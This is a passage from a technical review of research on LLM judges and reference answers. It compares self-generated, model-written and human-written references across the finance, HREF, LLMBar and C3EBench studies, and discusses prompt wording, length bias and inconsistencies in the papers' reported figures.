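Without a reference, the judge gets 70 verdicts right. If it uses its own answers as references and always follows them, each verdict is right exactly when its answer is. The judge then gains the 15 items where only its answer was right and loses the 10 where only its verdict was right, for a total of 75. The correlation between answering and judging correctly rises from 0.38 to 1.

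If the 15 in the top row and the 10 in the bottom row trade places, the unaided judge gets 75 verdicts right, and following its own answers lowers that to 70. The correlation still rises from 0.38 to 1. Following its own answers makes the judge more accurate only if it is better at answering than at judging, which the correlation doesn't measure.

The 15 items in the bottom right corner are a separate problem, because the judge's answer and its verdict are both wrong. This is most serious when the response makes the same mistake as the judge. If a judge calculates the surface area of the cube as 144 and then reads a response that also gives 144, the match looks like confirmation. Writing the reference beforehand prevents the judge from copying an error from the response, but it doesn't prevent both models from making the same error independently. A second attempt by the same judge helps only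 if the mistake was random. If it was systematic, a better model or a person has to correct it.

Real judges don't follow the illustration exactly. When the judge's answer and the response are both wrong but different, the mismatch leads the judge to reject the response, which is the correct verdict. This can happen often on multiple-choice questions because they have several wrong options. It may help explain why self-generated references began to beat ordinary step-by-step judging on MMLU Pro once the judge could answer only about half the questions, though they did worse below that level. *Do Before You Judge* warns that the threshold will vary between datasets, and it tested only the marking of single answers. When the judge compares two responses, a wrong reference that matches neither doesn't help, because rejecting both doesn't settle which one is better.

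### Finance questions with an expert's answer

Krumdick and colleagues wanted questions that are hard for the judge but have clear answers. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with full worked answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. One question is about a two-year telephone lease that starts on April 1, 2023, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. Only $3,000 of that has been paid, so the accounts must show the remaining $4,875 as owed.

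*No Free Labels* added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references, and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models, for a total of 1,200 responses. Each response received three human labels of "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and graders marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. The team discarded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". In the published labels, for example, one GPT-4o response from a conversation about the risk of a two-stock portfolio has one "incorrect" and two "not sure".

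Five of the six models then served as judges; the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, couldn't keep to the required format. In one task they marked single responses as correct or incorrect. In another they chose between a correct and an incorrect response, seeing each pair in both orders. Cohen's κ measures their agreement with the human graders after allowing for chance. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that agrees with the graders on 80% of items when chance would give 50% has a κ of 0.6.

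The next table shows κ for the pairwise task, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Self-generated reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
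| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Self-generated references raised agreement for all five judges on questions they could answer. On questions they couldn't answer, agreement fell for four of the judges and rose for none. Most of these drops are within the margin of error, including GPT-4o's fall from 0.30 to 0.16, but the overall pattern is roughly consistent with the illustration. Without a reference, four of the judges still did somewhat better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly, and a wrong reference of their own could lead them to change those correct verdicts.

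The results for marking single responses are more mixed. On questions the judges couldn't answer, Llama's κ rose from 0.13 to 0.23 with its own reference and Qwen's rose from 0.08 to 0.21, while κ for the other three judges fell slightly. The margins of error are wide, but small gains are plausible because a judge with a wrong reference can still catch a different wrong answer.

Human-written references made by far the largest difference where the judge's own answer was wrong. The study's design may explain some of this. The human graders saw the same references and were instructed to grade as if they were correct, so a judge given the references has an advantage in matching the graders' labels. The references also contain slips. One question gives the appraised value of some securities as $550,750,000, but the expert's answer uses $550,744,248.99. The final ratio still comes to 34.53%, so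 this slip doesn't affect the result.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o, the best of them at finance, answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. Today's models would probably get many more right and need less help on this set. But the same difficulty would return with harder questions, which people need to tell the best models apart.

### Correct references from a person or a model

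To find out what makes a reference useful, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. One kind was GPT-4o's own answers, which the graders had confirmed. Another was the human references that people had edited to reach a wrong conclusion in much the same style. As a control, the team also used references from other questions. The table gives κ across the five judges.

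| Reference | All these questions | Judge's own answer right | Judge's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, confirmed correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| From another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o's confirmed answers produced about two thirds as much improvement as the human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. The human references are therefore unlikely to have helped mainly because the graders had seen the same text. The paper concludes that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a human wrote it, and recommends that people at least check model-written references. Checking should take much less than the hour it took to produce each question and answer from scratch.

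The wrong references did their damage on questions the judge could answer, where κ fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On the other questions agreement was already low and hardly changed. A wrong reference thus cancelled knowledge that the judge had. An unrelated reference did much less harm overall, presumably because a judge can see that an answer about leases has nothing to do with a question about bonds. (Its overall κ can be higher than both of its partial ones because the correction for chance differs between groups.)

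However, the prompt stated that the reference was always correct, so a judge that rejected a right answer for contradicting it was following its instructions. When given a reference that mixed up annuities and individual retirement accounts, GPT-4o instead pointed out the errors and accepted the correct response. The researchers saw this behavior several times, but only from GPT-4o. More often, a judge that accepted a response contradicting a wrong reference had misread the two as agreeing.

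### A small judge with a better reference

Qwen 2.5 7B answered only 46.3% of the finance questions correctly, far fewer than GPT-4o. Yet when marking single responses, Qwen had a κ of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 with references it wrote itself. A second version of the prompt gave nearly the same figures, 0.63 and 0.53.

A reference answer lets the judge check a response without solving the task itself. In the lease example, a judge without one has to know that the expense is spread over the term of the lease, count nine months and subtract the first payment. With the expert's answer, it only has to check whether the response reaches $7,875 and $4,875 by valid steps, which a small model can often do. If GPT-4o used a mistaken answer of its own, it would be carefully comparing the response against the wrong figures.

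The advantage depends on both the reference and the format. GPT-4o reached 0.68 with human-written references, so it was at least as good a judge as Qwen when both had the same help. In the pairwise task, Qwen with human references and GPT-4o with its own references scored about the same, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86. This matters for instruction adherence because most studies of it use pairs. Each pair in this experiment contained one correct response, and seeing it next to an incorrect one may have given GPT-4o some of the help that Qwen got from the expert.

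Comparing a response with a reference still requires a judge that can read both. Krumdick and colleagues also tried choosing the response that shared more words with the human reference. BLEU reached a κ of only 0.15, and the best overlap measure reached 0.28. Every judge with a human reference did better than any automatic alternative, including reward models, which predict what people will prefer.

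### When the judge marks its own work

On average, judges accepted incorrect responses more often when they had written those responses themselves. This happened with every kind of reference, but the gap was especially large when the judge used a self-generated reference or none at all. Human-written references reduced both the gap and the two kinds of error.

Shared errors are a simpler explanation for much of this effect, often called self-preference, than the model recognising and favouring its own writing. A model that misunderstands how to account for a lease will make the same mistake when it answers, when it writes the reference and when it judges. In this study, a judge marking its own response was probably comparing a text with itself, because the paper describes the self-generated references as the judge's own responses to the questions.

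A judge that ranks several models gives an advantage to any model that makes the same mistakes, even when the judge isn't grading its own work. A newer version of the judge's model, or a model trained on its output, could well make those mistakes. Confirming that the references are correct removes the shared errors, though Krumdick and colleagues caution that even a verified answer may favour the model that wrote it.

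### From a wrong answer to a misread instruction

This evidence is mainly about correctness, which is only part of instruction adherence. A response can reach the right figure and ignore a request to show no working. For adherence, the closest equivalent of a wrong answer is a misread instruction. If the instruction asks about "smaller fish to fry" and the judge reads the familiar "bigger fish to fry", its reference will explain the wrong phrase and match a response that does the same. The judge will then have repeated its own mistake, but the match will look like confirmation of its reading.

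Judges probably make many adherence errors on tasks they can do themselves. A judge that can calculate the surface area of a cube may still prefer a fluent explanation of the formula when it sees one. This case is in the top right corner of the illustration, where the judge's own answer is right but its unaided verdict is wrong, so a self-generated reference should help. If the judges could already do most of the LLMBar tasks, GPT-4o had little knowledge to add, which would also explain why its references were barely better than the judges' own. The finance questions are different because the judges often couldn't answer them.

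Some instructions are easier to check than to carry out. If a model can count words but can't write a sentence of exactly 23 words, its reference will be wrong on an item it could have judged correctly without one, so a self-generated reference can do the most harm on tasks like this. When an instruction has many good answers, the judge's ability to do the task doesn't predict how useful its reference will be for judging.

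Testing these predictions would require labels for the references as well as the responses. People could mark whether each judge's own answer to an LLMBar instruction follows that instruction, and researchers could then fill in the two-by-two table for adherence, with and without the reference.

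## Human-written references and agreement with human raters

The finance questions in *No Free Labels* had definite answers, so an expert's answer could usually settle whether a response was correct. For many other instructions, such as "Write a poem about tacos", a human-written answer is only one of many good ones, and people disagree about which response is better. To test whether human-written answers still help, Lyu and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human preferences on eleven types of task when they built the HREF benchmark.

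### How HREF measures agreement

The test used 438 instructions, each with one human-written answer. For each instruction, the team took responses from four of 32 models and paired each with a response from Llama-3.1-405B. Two of the four responses were longer than Llama's and two were shorter. This gave 1,752 pairs.

The raters were 16 native English speakers with university degrees, recruited online, who had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly in a qualification test. Four people rated each pair, and they could call a tie. Unlike the graders in the finance study, they didn't see the human-written answer, so they can't have preferred a response because it matched that answer.

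To score a judge on a pair, the team set one rater's choice aside and checked whether the judge agreed with the most common choice among the other three. They repeated this for each of the four raters and averaged the results. For a human baseline, they compared the rater they had set aside with the other three, which gave 67.0% agreement across all pairs.

That baseline understates how well people do. When the raters split two against two, removing any one of them leaves a majority for the other side, so the human score for that pair is zero, whereas a judge gets half credit whichever response it picks. A judge that scores above 67.0% is therefore not necessarily better than a person.

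### Where a human answer helped

The table shows percent agreement for the two best judges, with and without the human-written answer in the prompt. The last column gives HREF's method for each type of task. "Similarity" means that RoBERTa, a small language model, converts each text into a list of numbers, and the response closer to the human answer wins.

| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, no reference | Llama-3.1-70B, human reference | GPT-4 Turbo, no reference | GPT-4 Turbo, human reference | HREF's method |
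|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | Judge alone |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 | Similarity |
| Questions about a given text | 64.8 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 67.8 | Judge with reference |
| Extraction | 69.7 | 75.6 | 72.5 | 75.6 | Judge with reference |
| Generation | 64.1 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 63.1 | Judge with reference |
| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 72.5 | Judge with reference |
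| Summarization | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 64.4 | Judge alone |
| Classification | 66.0 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 68.1 | Judge with reference |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 64.3 | Similarity |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 | Judge with reference |
| Numerical data | 66.8 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 70.5 | Judge with reference |
| All | 66.2 | 67.9 | 64.8 | 66.4 | Mixed |

Human answers helped most reliably on tasks where a response is easy to check. With them, both judges in the table and the older GPT-4 agreed more with people on extraction, classification, numerical data and questions about a given text. They didn't help on brainstorming, probably because a good list of ideas can differ completely from the reference. On open questions, summaries and fact checking, the two GPT judges improved while Llama got worse. Small differences in the table mean little because each type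 of task has only about 160 pairs on average, so two points is about three pairs.

The smallest judge, another Llama 3.1 model, fell from 58.7% to 56.8% overall. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to use a human answer properly. But small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B gained so much on the finance questions. The type of question may also matter, since checking a figure is easier than deciding whether one poem is as good as another.

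The paper's headline gain of up to 3.2 points matches two results. GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 59.4% to 62.6% when it had the human answers. Llama-3.1-70B also gained 3.2 points, from 66.2% to 69.4%, but only with the mixed method in the last column. The team chose the best method for each type of task using the same pairs they then used to measure agreement, so the second figure is probably a little too high. With a human reference for every task, Llama gained only 1.7 points.

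Even that gain may not be entirely due to the reference. The prompts printed in the paper use different worked examples depending on whether they include a human answer. In a separate comparison, changing the examples alone lowered Llama's agreement from 68.4% to 66.2%. However, the paper prints the same template under two captions, so the difference in examples could be a printing mistake.

On fact checking, RoBERTa's similarity score agreed with human raters 71.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for Llama with the same human-written answers in its prompt. The answers evidently contained useful information that Llama did not use. On open questions, the similarity score agreed with raters 60.5% of the time, only two points more than Llama, and choosing the shorter response did better, at 61.6%.

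Using similarity for open questions has produced odd results in the finished benchmark, which has 4,258 instructions and answers written by hired experts. A model's score is how often it beats Llama-3.1-405B, with ties counting as half. An old 13-billion-parameter model, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, scores 9.9% overall but 90.2% on open questions. Mistral Large, one of the top-ranked models, scores 58.8% on them. I doubt that the old model answers open questions better. More likely, its short, plain answers resemble what the experts wrote.

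### Human and model-written references compared

Lyu and colleagues argue that human answers give a judge a perspective that model-written answers lack. To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same instructions and repeated the experiment with its answers as references. All four judges agreed more with people when the reference was human-written.

The two automatic similarity measures, RoBERTa and ROUGE, did better with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as references. The paper attributes this to models writing like each other, which makes a model-written reference closer in wording to the responses. This suggests that human references have an advantage only when the judge can compare content and not just wording.

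The team also asked the judges to compare the human answers with model responses, and all the judges strongly preferred the model responses. Adding a human answer to the prompt helped three of the judges even though they would have chosen a model response over it. Letting a judge pick its own references from a mixture of human and model answers would therefore be risky, because it would probably reject many of the human ones.

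None of this shows what the human answers added. They could have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo's, or just shorter. The comparison also used only one model to write answers, and newer models would make fewer mistakes.

### Correcting GPT-4o's references

Shi and colleagues reduced the human work by having a person correct a model's references instead of writing new ones. GPT-4o had misjudged some of LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs when using its own references. The team randomly chose 23 of these misjudged pairs, and one author, an expert in language processing, revised the references for them. The table shows percent accuracy on the full adversarial set. The last two columns use RefEval, the team's main prompt.

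| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With 23 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

If every pair counts equally, each gain from the corrections amounts to five or six pairs, which is a small share of the whole set but about a quarter of the 23 pairs that could change. The gains were mostly similar with RefMatch, the team's similarity-only prompt, but Llama's score rose by 4.0 points, or about 13 pairs. With that prompt, Llama had scored slightly lower using GPT-4o's uncorrected references than using no reference, so it had more room to improve with better ones.

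The expert worked from the instruction and GPT-4o's draft, without seeing either response or the correct label. This safeguard is important because someone who had seen both responses could have written a reference that resembled the correct one, perhaps without meaning to, making it easy for the judge to pick that response.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o had already misjudged all 23 pairs, so new references could correct its mistakes but could hardly cause new ones. Even a rewrite no better than the original might have changed a few of those verdicts. A fair test would also correct references for pairs that GPT-4o had judged correctly and count how many verdicts became wrong. A control in which GPT-4o rewrites its own references without human input would also help.

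The results for the other three judges are stronger evidence because the team didn't choose the pairs from those judges' mistakes, so the judges could have lost some correct verdicts. But they had used the same GPT-4o references and may well have made many of the same errors, so they had more room to improve on these pairs than on typical ones.

GPT-4o's figures are also inconsistent. The paper's main results give it 88.9% on the adversarial set with RefEval and its own references, not 86.8%. Compared with 88.9%, the 88.4% it reached with the corrected references would be a small loss rather than a gain. Its figures for RefMatch and for judging without a reference are the same in both places.

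Corrected references probably help strong judges on difficult pairs, but this experiment can't reliably measure the size of the effect. It also doesn't show what would happen if an expert corrected all 319 references. The expert would have little to add where GPT-4o's reference was already good.

### Correctness, brevity and style

A human-written reference might be useful because a person may read an unusual instruction correctly where a model answers a more familiar version of it. It might also be useful because people tend to write less than chatbots, or because they write in a different style. The reason matters because if it is length, a developer could get a short reference from a model by adding one line to the prompt.

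The best evidence is for correctness. On the finance questions, model-written answers that graders had confirmed provided much of the benefit of human-written ones. The LLMBar corrections also support this, though less firmly. The expert started from GPT-4o's text and focused on making it correct and complete, so much of the model's style presumably remained.

Brevity may explain part of the result in HREF. Even with the lengths balanced, raters leaned towards shorter responses. Always choosing the shorter response agreed with them 53.2% of the time, and always choosing the longer one 43.1%. The guidelines encouraged this with an example in which a one-sentence answer about the AK-47 rifle is preferred to a paragraph about its history. Human references also made Llama-3.1-70B less biased towards long responses, so that it chose the longer response only 1.4 percentage points more often than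 the shorter one.

There is little direct evidence about style because none of these studies varies it while keeping content and length fixed. A study could have a model rewrite each human answer in the model's own style, with the same facts and about the same number of words. If judges did equally well with the rewritten answers, human style would be adding nothing. Cutting the model's own answers to the length of the human ones would similarly test the effect of brevity.

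### Professional writing as a reference

Researchers can get human references without paying anyone to answer instructions by collecting existing texts and writing instructions to fit them. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with stories, speeches, essays, contracts and other documents to build C3EBench, a writing benchmark with 1,258 tasks in Chinese and English. In some tasks, a model writes a complete text, with or without an outline. In others, it fills a gap or revises a draft. Because each instruction comes from the finished text, there is little risk that the reference reflects a misreading of the instruction.

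To check their judge, GPT-5.2, the team had 36 people with a background in writing score responses to 200 of the instructions. The table shows how often, in percent, the judge preferred the same response as these experts.

| Task | Full prompt | Without scoring rubric | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap | 88 | 76 | 72 |
| Write from an outline | 88 | 78 | 64 |
| Revise a draft | 90 | 74 | 64 |
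| Write a complete text | 92 | 72 | 56 |

These drops are much larger than anything in HREF, and I wouldn't take them at face value. The experts' guidelines for gap-filling included the same reference and treated it as an example worth four points, so the experts and the judge were partly working from a shared answer. The judge's rubrics for gap-filling and outlines define six points as equal to the reference, so removing the reference also removes the answer that defines that score. The samples may also be small, since every percentage is even, as it would be with 50 comparisons per task.

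Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a smaller effect on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with detailed scoring criteria. They measured the correlation between judges' scores and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the reference lowered the correlation from 0.666 to 0.638 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.581 for Llama-3.1-70B. Removing the criteria lowered it more, to 0.591 and 0.555.

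The reference helped much more when the judge had no criteria. Without criteria, removing the reference lowered GPT-4o from 0.591 to 0.487 and Llama from 0.555 to 0.346. References and criteria seem to provide much of the same information, so someone who already has good criteria can expect to gain less from paying for references. The experiment tests whether having a reference helps, but not whether it matters that a person wrote it.

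### When the expert's answer is worse

Human authorship doesn't guarantee a good reference. Feng and colleagues did a blind comparison of their professional texts with responses from three models. In 10.5% of cases a model's response was better and they used it as the reference instead, so some of their "human" references were written by models.

Experts writing from scratch can do worse than models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 scores answers to medical questions against criteria. Doctors working without AI scored lowest. They could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 were scoring higher than the doctors. GPT-4.1 was scoring its own answers as well as the others, though its scores agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed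 with each other. One of the five things it scored was completeness, which may have lowered the scores of short answers.

Models have improved a lot since then. For many instructions, experts would now probably spend their time better checking a strong model's answer than writing a new one, as long as they can still spot its mistakes.

We also don't know how much a verdict depends on who wrote the reference. HREF, C3EBench and the LLMBar corrections each have one reference per instruction, so we can't tell from them how much two writers would differ or whether the judge would then change its verdict. On open questions, an HREF rater matched the majority of the other three only 59.5% of the time, which suggests that two writers' references could also differ widely there. Having two people independently answer even a hundred of the instructions would give a useful estimate.

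As with model-written references, reuse spreads the cost. Suppose a writer spends an hour on each answer at the $16 an hour that HREF's raters earned, which is probably too little for an expert. Lyu and colleagues ranked 37 models, so each answer could serve 37 comparisons at about 43 cents each, roughly half the price of one human verdict. Their 7,008 human verdicts would have cost around $5,600. Adding a new model would require new verdicts but could use the same references.

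## The wording of the prompt and the source of the reference

In the judging experiments by Shi and colleagues, changing the judging prompt raised accuracy more than using a better reference writer. Replacing weak judges' own references with GPT-4o's, in the same prompt, raised average accuracy by less than a point. Keeping GPT-4o's references and changing the prompt raised it by about five points. Rewriting the prompt also costs almost nothing, while better reference writers usually cost more than weaker ones.

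The judges were eleven open models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen 2.5 72B, all weaker than GPT-4o. They judged 1,385 pairs with human labels, each in both orders. The pairs came from five datasets: the two LLMBar sets, MTBench, InstruSum and part of HREF. Each dataset counts equally in the averages, so each of the 100 LLMBar Natural pairs counts about four times as much as each of the 411 InstruSum pairs.

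The 355 HREF pairs cover classification, extraction, generation, rewriting and questions about a given text, and HREF's own method gives the judge a reference for all five. Shi and colleagues left out brainstorming and open questions partly because they are more subjective, and summaries because InstruSum already covers them. These reasons are sensible, but the selection of tasks favours references.

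### RefEval and RefMatch

The main prompt, RefEval, presents the reference as an example of a successful answer, but the judge still has to decide which response follows the instruction better.

RefMatch has the judge choose the response more similar to the reference, which the prompt calls the "ground truth". This differs somewhat from the old overlap method because the instruction determines what counts as similar. The judge must first work out which aspects of the reference are essential. Shared words don't count if a response has the wrong number of elements. For example, if the instruction asks for three health tips, a response with five doesn't match the reference, even if it includes all three of the reference's tips.

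Shi and colleagues also wrote a reference-free version of RefEval. It keeps the general directions about following the instruction precisely, getting facts right and keeping the answer brief, but leaves out everything about a reference. Comparing the two prompts gives an estimate of how much of RefEval's improvement comes from better general wording.

### Separating the wording from the reference

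The next table shows average accuracy in percent for the eleven judges. The rules prompt comes from LLMBar and puts the reference under a heading, with no directions for using it.

| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | LLMBar Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | None | 72.3 | 61.7 |
| Rules | Self-generated | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Rules | GPT-4o | 74.0 | 66.3 |
| RefEval's counterpart | None | 73.7 | 67.8 |
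| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1 | 74.9 |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7 | 74.1 |

GPT-4o's reference added less than two points with the rules prompt but more than five with the new one. If the gains from the new wording and the reference had just added up, RefEval would have scored about 75.4%. It scored almost four points more, so the judges seem to have made much better use of the reference when the prompt included instructions for using it. On the Adversarial set, the new wording helped a lot even without a reference, and combining the two added only about 2.5 points beyond their separate gains.

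RefEval adds both a reference and several directions about it to its counterpart, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects. The experiment also never tested the RefEval prompt with references that the eleven judges wrote themselves. That version would be the cheapest to use because it needs no stronger model, but a prompt that encourages a weak judge to rely on its own answer could do more harm.

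RefEval's lead varies by dataset. The study included five reference-free prompts, and none was best on every dataset. RefEval beat the best one for each dataset by 5.4 points on HREF, 3.5 on InstruSum, 3.4 on LLMBar Adversarial and 2.7 on LLMBar Natural. It led by only 0.2 points on MTBench, because HREF's reference-free prompt reached 76.5% there. Someone judging ordinary chatbot conversations might therefore do just as well with that prompt and no reference.

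The results on InstruSum's summaries are more encouraging. RefEval reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for its reference-free counterpart. With the rules prompt, self-generated references slightly lowered accuracy, as they had in the larger study by Liu and colleagues, and GPT-4o's references barely raised it. A reference can evidently help with summaries if the prompt explains how to use it.

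### Which directions matter

In one variant of the prompt, Shi and colleagues kept the LLMBar rules, called the reference the ground truth and told the judge to use it to understand what a successful answer looks like. This variant scored 75.2% overall and 67.2% on the Adversarial set, only about a point more than the rules prompt with the same reference under a plain heading. Presenting the reference as a model of success therefore explains little of RefEval's lead. More of it probably comes from the specific directions to check facts, compare closely and penalise extra content.

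The position of the reference could also matter. RefEval and RefMatch put it before the two responses, while the variant, the rules prompt and HREF's prompt put it after them. These judges process text in order, so a judge given the reference first can use it while processing each response. The prompts that put GPT-4o's reference after the responses scored between 74.0% and 76.2%, below both RefEval and RefMatch. Moving the reference without changing the wording would show how much of the difference comes from position.

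More recent judges are also sensitive to the directions that accompany a reference. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges the same references with different checking procedures. One dataset, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Half of the responses copied the reference exactly, and the other half contained only some of its answers. The judge had to label those incomplete responses as partly supported.

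Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 77.8% of the ASQA responses correctly when the prompt told it to split the response into claims and check each against the reference. It reached 85.0% with a general rubric and 97.5% when it split the reference into claims and checked that the response covered each one. With the same three prompts, GPT-4.1 labelled 56.5%, 72.0% and 93.3% correctly. An incomplete response can pass every check if the judge looks only at the claims in the response, but checking for each claim in the reference reveals what is missing.

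The ASQA labels measure coverage of the reference, which is also what the winning procedure checks. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, the same three procedures were within 1.5 points of each other for Opus. The ASQA results are still relevant to instruction adherence, because a response can also depart from an instruction by leaving something out. RefEval has the judge look for content that goes beyond the reference, but it has no matching rule for missing content, only a general rule that the response must complete every requirement.

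### The rule against extra content

RefEval and RefMatch both discourage content that goes beyond the reference. In the cube example, this rule helps when the reference is "96", because the long explanation of the formula is extra content. But it could penalise a response that gives 96 with a useful line of working. The rule works well when the better response is usually the shorter one, which is often true in LLMBar, and HREF's raters also leaned towards shorter responses. RefEval gained most over its reference-free counterpart on these datasets, by 7.3 points on HREF and 7.1 on LLMBar Adversarial.

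A preference for brevity probably doesn't explain everything, because the reference-free counterpart already calls for brief responses without unnecessary explanation. That prompt scored 6.1 points higher than the rules prompt on the Adversarial set but 3.7 points lower on MTBench. According to Liu and colleagues, MTBench responses average 192 words, compared with 112 for the Adversarial set, so a strict preference for short answers may suit MTBench poorly. RefEval raised MTBench accuracy from 70.9% to 76.7%. GPT-4o's reference may have shown the judge how much detail a good answer to each question needs.

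If so, the effect of the rule depends on who writes the reference. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared model responses with the target answers in several datasets and found that the models nearly always wrote much more, with GPT-4 models mostly writing three to ten times as much. A GPT-4o reference therefore leaves more room for explanation than an expert's one-line answer. A developer who replaces model-written references with human ones could unintentionally make the same prompt much stricter about length.

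Pairs with balanced lengths would be a better test. *JudgeBench* (2024) has 350 pairs in which correct responses average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and incorrect ones 561, so a preference for short responses would give RefEval little advantage. Another test would be to replace RefEval's two rules about length with an instruction from *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which tells the judge not to reward length, style or confidence by themselves. This would show how much those rules contribute.

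### Weak judges gain most

The table below shows accuracy in percent for each judge, averaged over the five datasets.

| Judge | Rules, no reference | RefEval's counterpart, no reference | RefEval, GPT-4o reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
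| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 71.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |

The strongest judges gained little from receiving the reference and its directions. Llama 3.1 70B improved by 0.3 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by 1.2, while Mistral Nemo improved by 9.5. Gemma 2 9B was an exception, since it was already fairly accurate but still gained 4.9 points and finished almost level with Llama 3.1 70B.

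Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points over the rules prompt, the most striking improvement in the paper's text, but 12.2 of those points came from the new general wording, before the judge had any reference. Weak judges also tend to benefit more from better prompts of any kind. When Liu and colleagues picked the best of fourteen alternatives to the rules prompt for each of 25 judges, the correlation between a judge's original accuracy and its gain was −0.455.

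Some figures in the table are doubtful. Mistral 7B's 47.0% is worse than guessing, and it conflicts with the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, where the same model averaged 59.8% with the rules prompt on four of these five datasets. Even if it had got every pair wrong on the fifth dataset, HREF, its average over all five would have been 47.9%. The low starting point probably comes from a failed run or a mistake in the table, and it makes this judge's improvement look too large.

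Going by the paper's scores and significance markings, nine of the eleven judges did significantly better with RefEval than with its reference-free counterpart, although the paper claims a significant improvement over the reference-free prompts for every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the table shows no significant difference between the two. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 82.4% with the reference and 83.3% without it, but the table marks the higher score as significantly worse.

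The discrepancy in the averages is larger. The individual scores average 72.0%, 75.8% and 80.0% across the judges, while the main results give 72.3%, 73.7% and 79.1% for the same three prompts. RefEval has the highest average either way. In the main results, most of its lead over the rules prompt comes from adding the reference and its directions, but in the individual scores, almost half comes from the new general wording.

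The benefit of having GPT-4o write the reference also depended on the judge's size. With the rules prompt, the six smallest judges averaged 69.4% with GPT-4o's references and 68.5% with their own. The two largest averaged 82.6% with GPT-4o's references and 82.9% with their own. These differences are small, but they fit the expectation that a stronger judge gains less from another model's answer.

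When GPT-4o judged with its own references, its average accuracy rose only from 86.8% with the reference-free counterpart to 87.6% with RefEval. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on the HREF pairs but rose from 85.4% to 88.9% on the Adversarial set. With the conflicting 86.8% from the experiment with human-corrected references, the average gain would be about 0.3 points instead of 0.8.

At this level, errors in the labels also start to matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found some doubtful labels in LLMBar's Adversarial set. In one Neighbor pair, advice about warping is labelled as a wrong answer to a question about detachment, but the two problems share many causes and remedies. According to the audit, the response labelled wrong is better than the vague one labelled correct. A judge that improves may therefore lose accuracy on some pairs.

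RefMatch helped the weaker judges but lowered GPT-4o's average to 84.6%. GPT-4o did worse with it than with the reference-free counterpart on every dataset except InstruSum. Deciding which response is closer to the reference is probably easier than deciding which is better, and that would help a weak judge. A strong judge can already recognise a good response that differs from the reference, and RefMatch discourages it from doing so.

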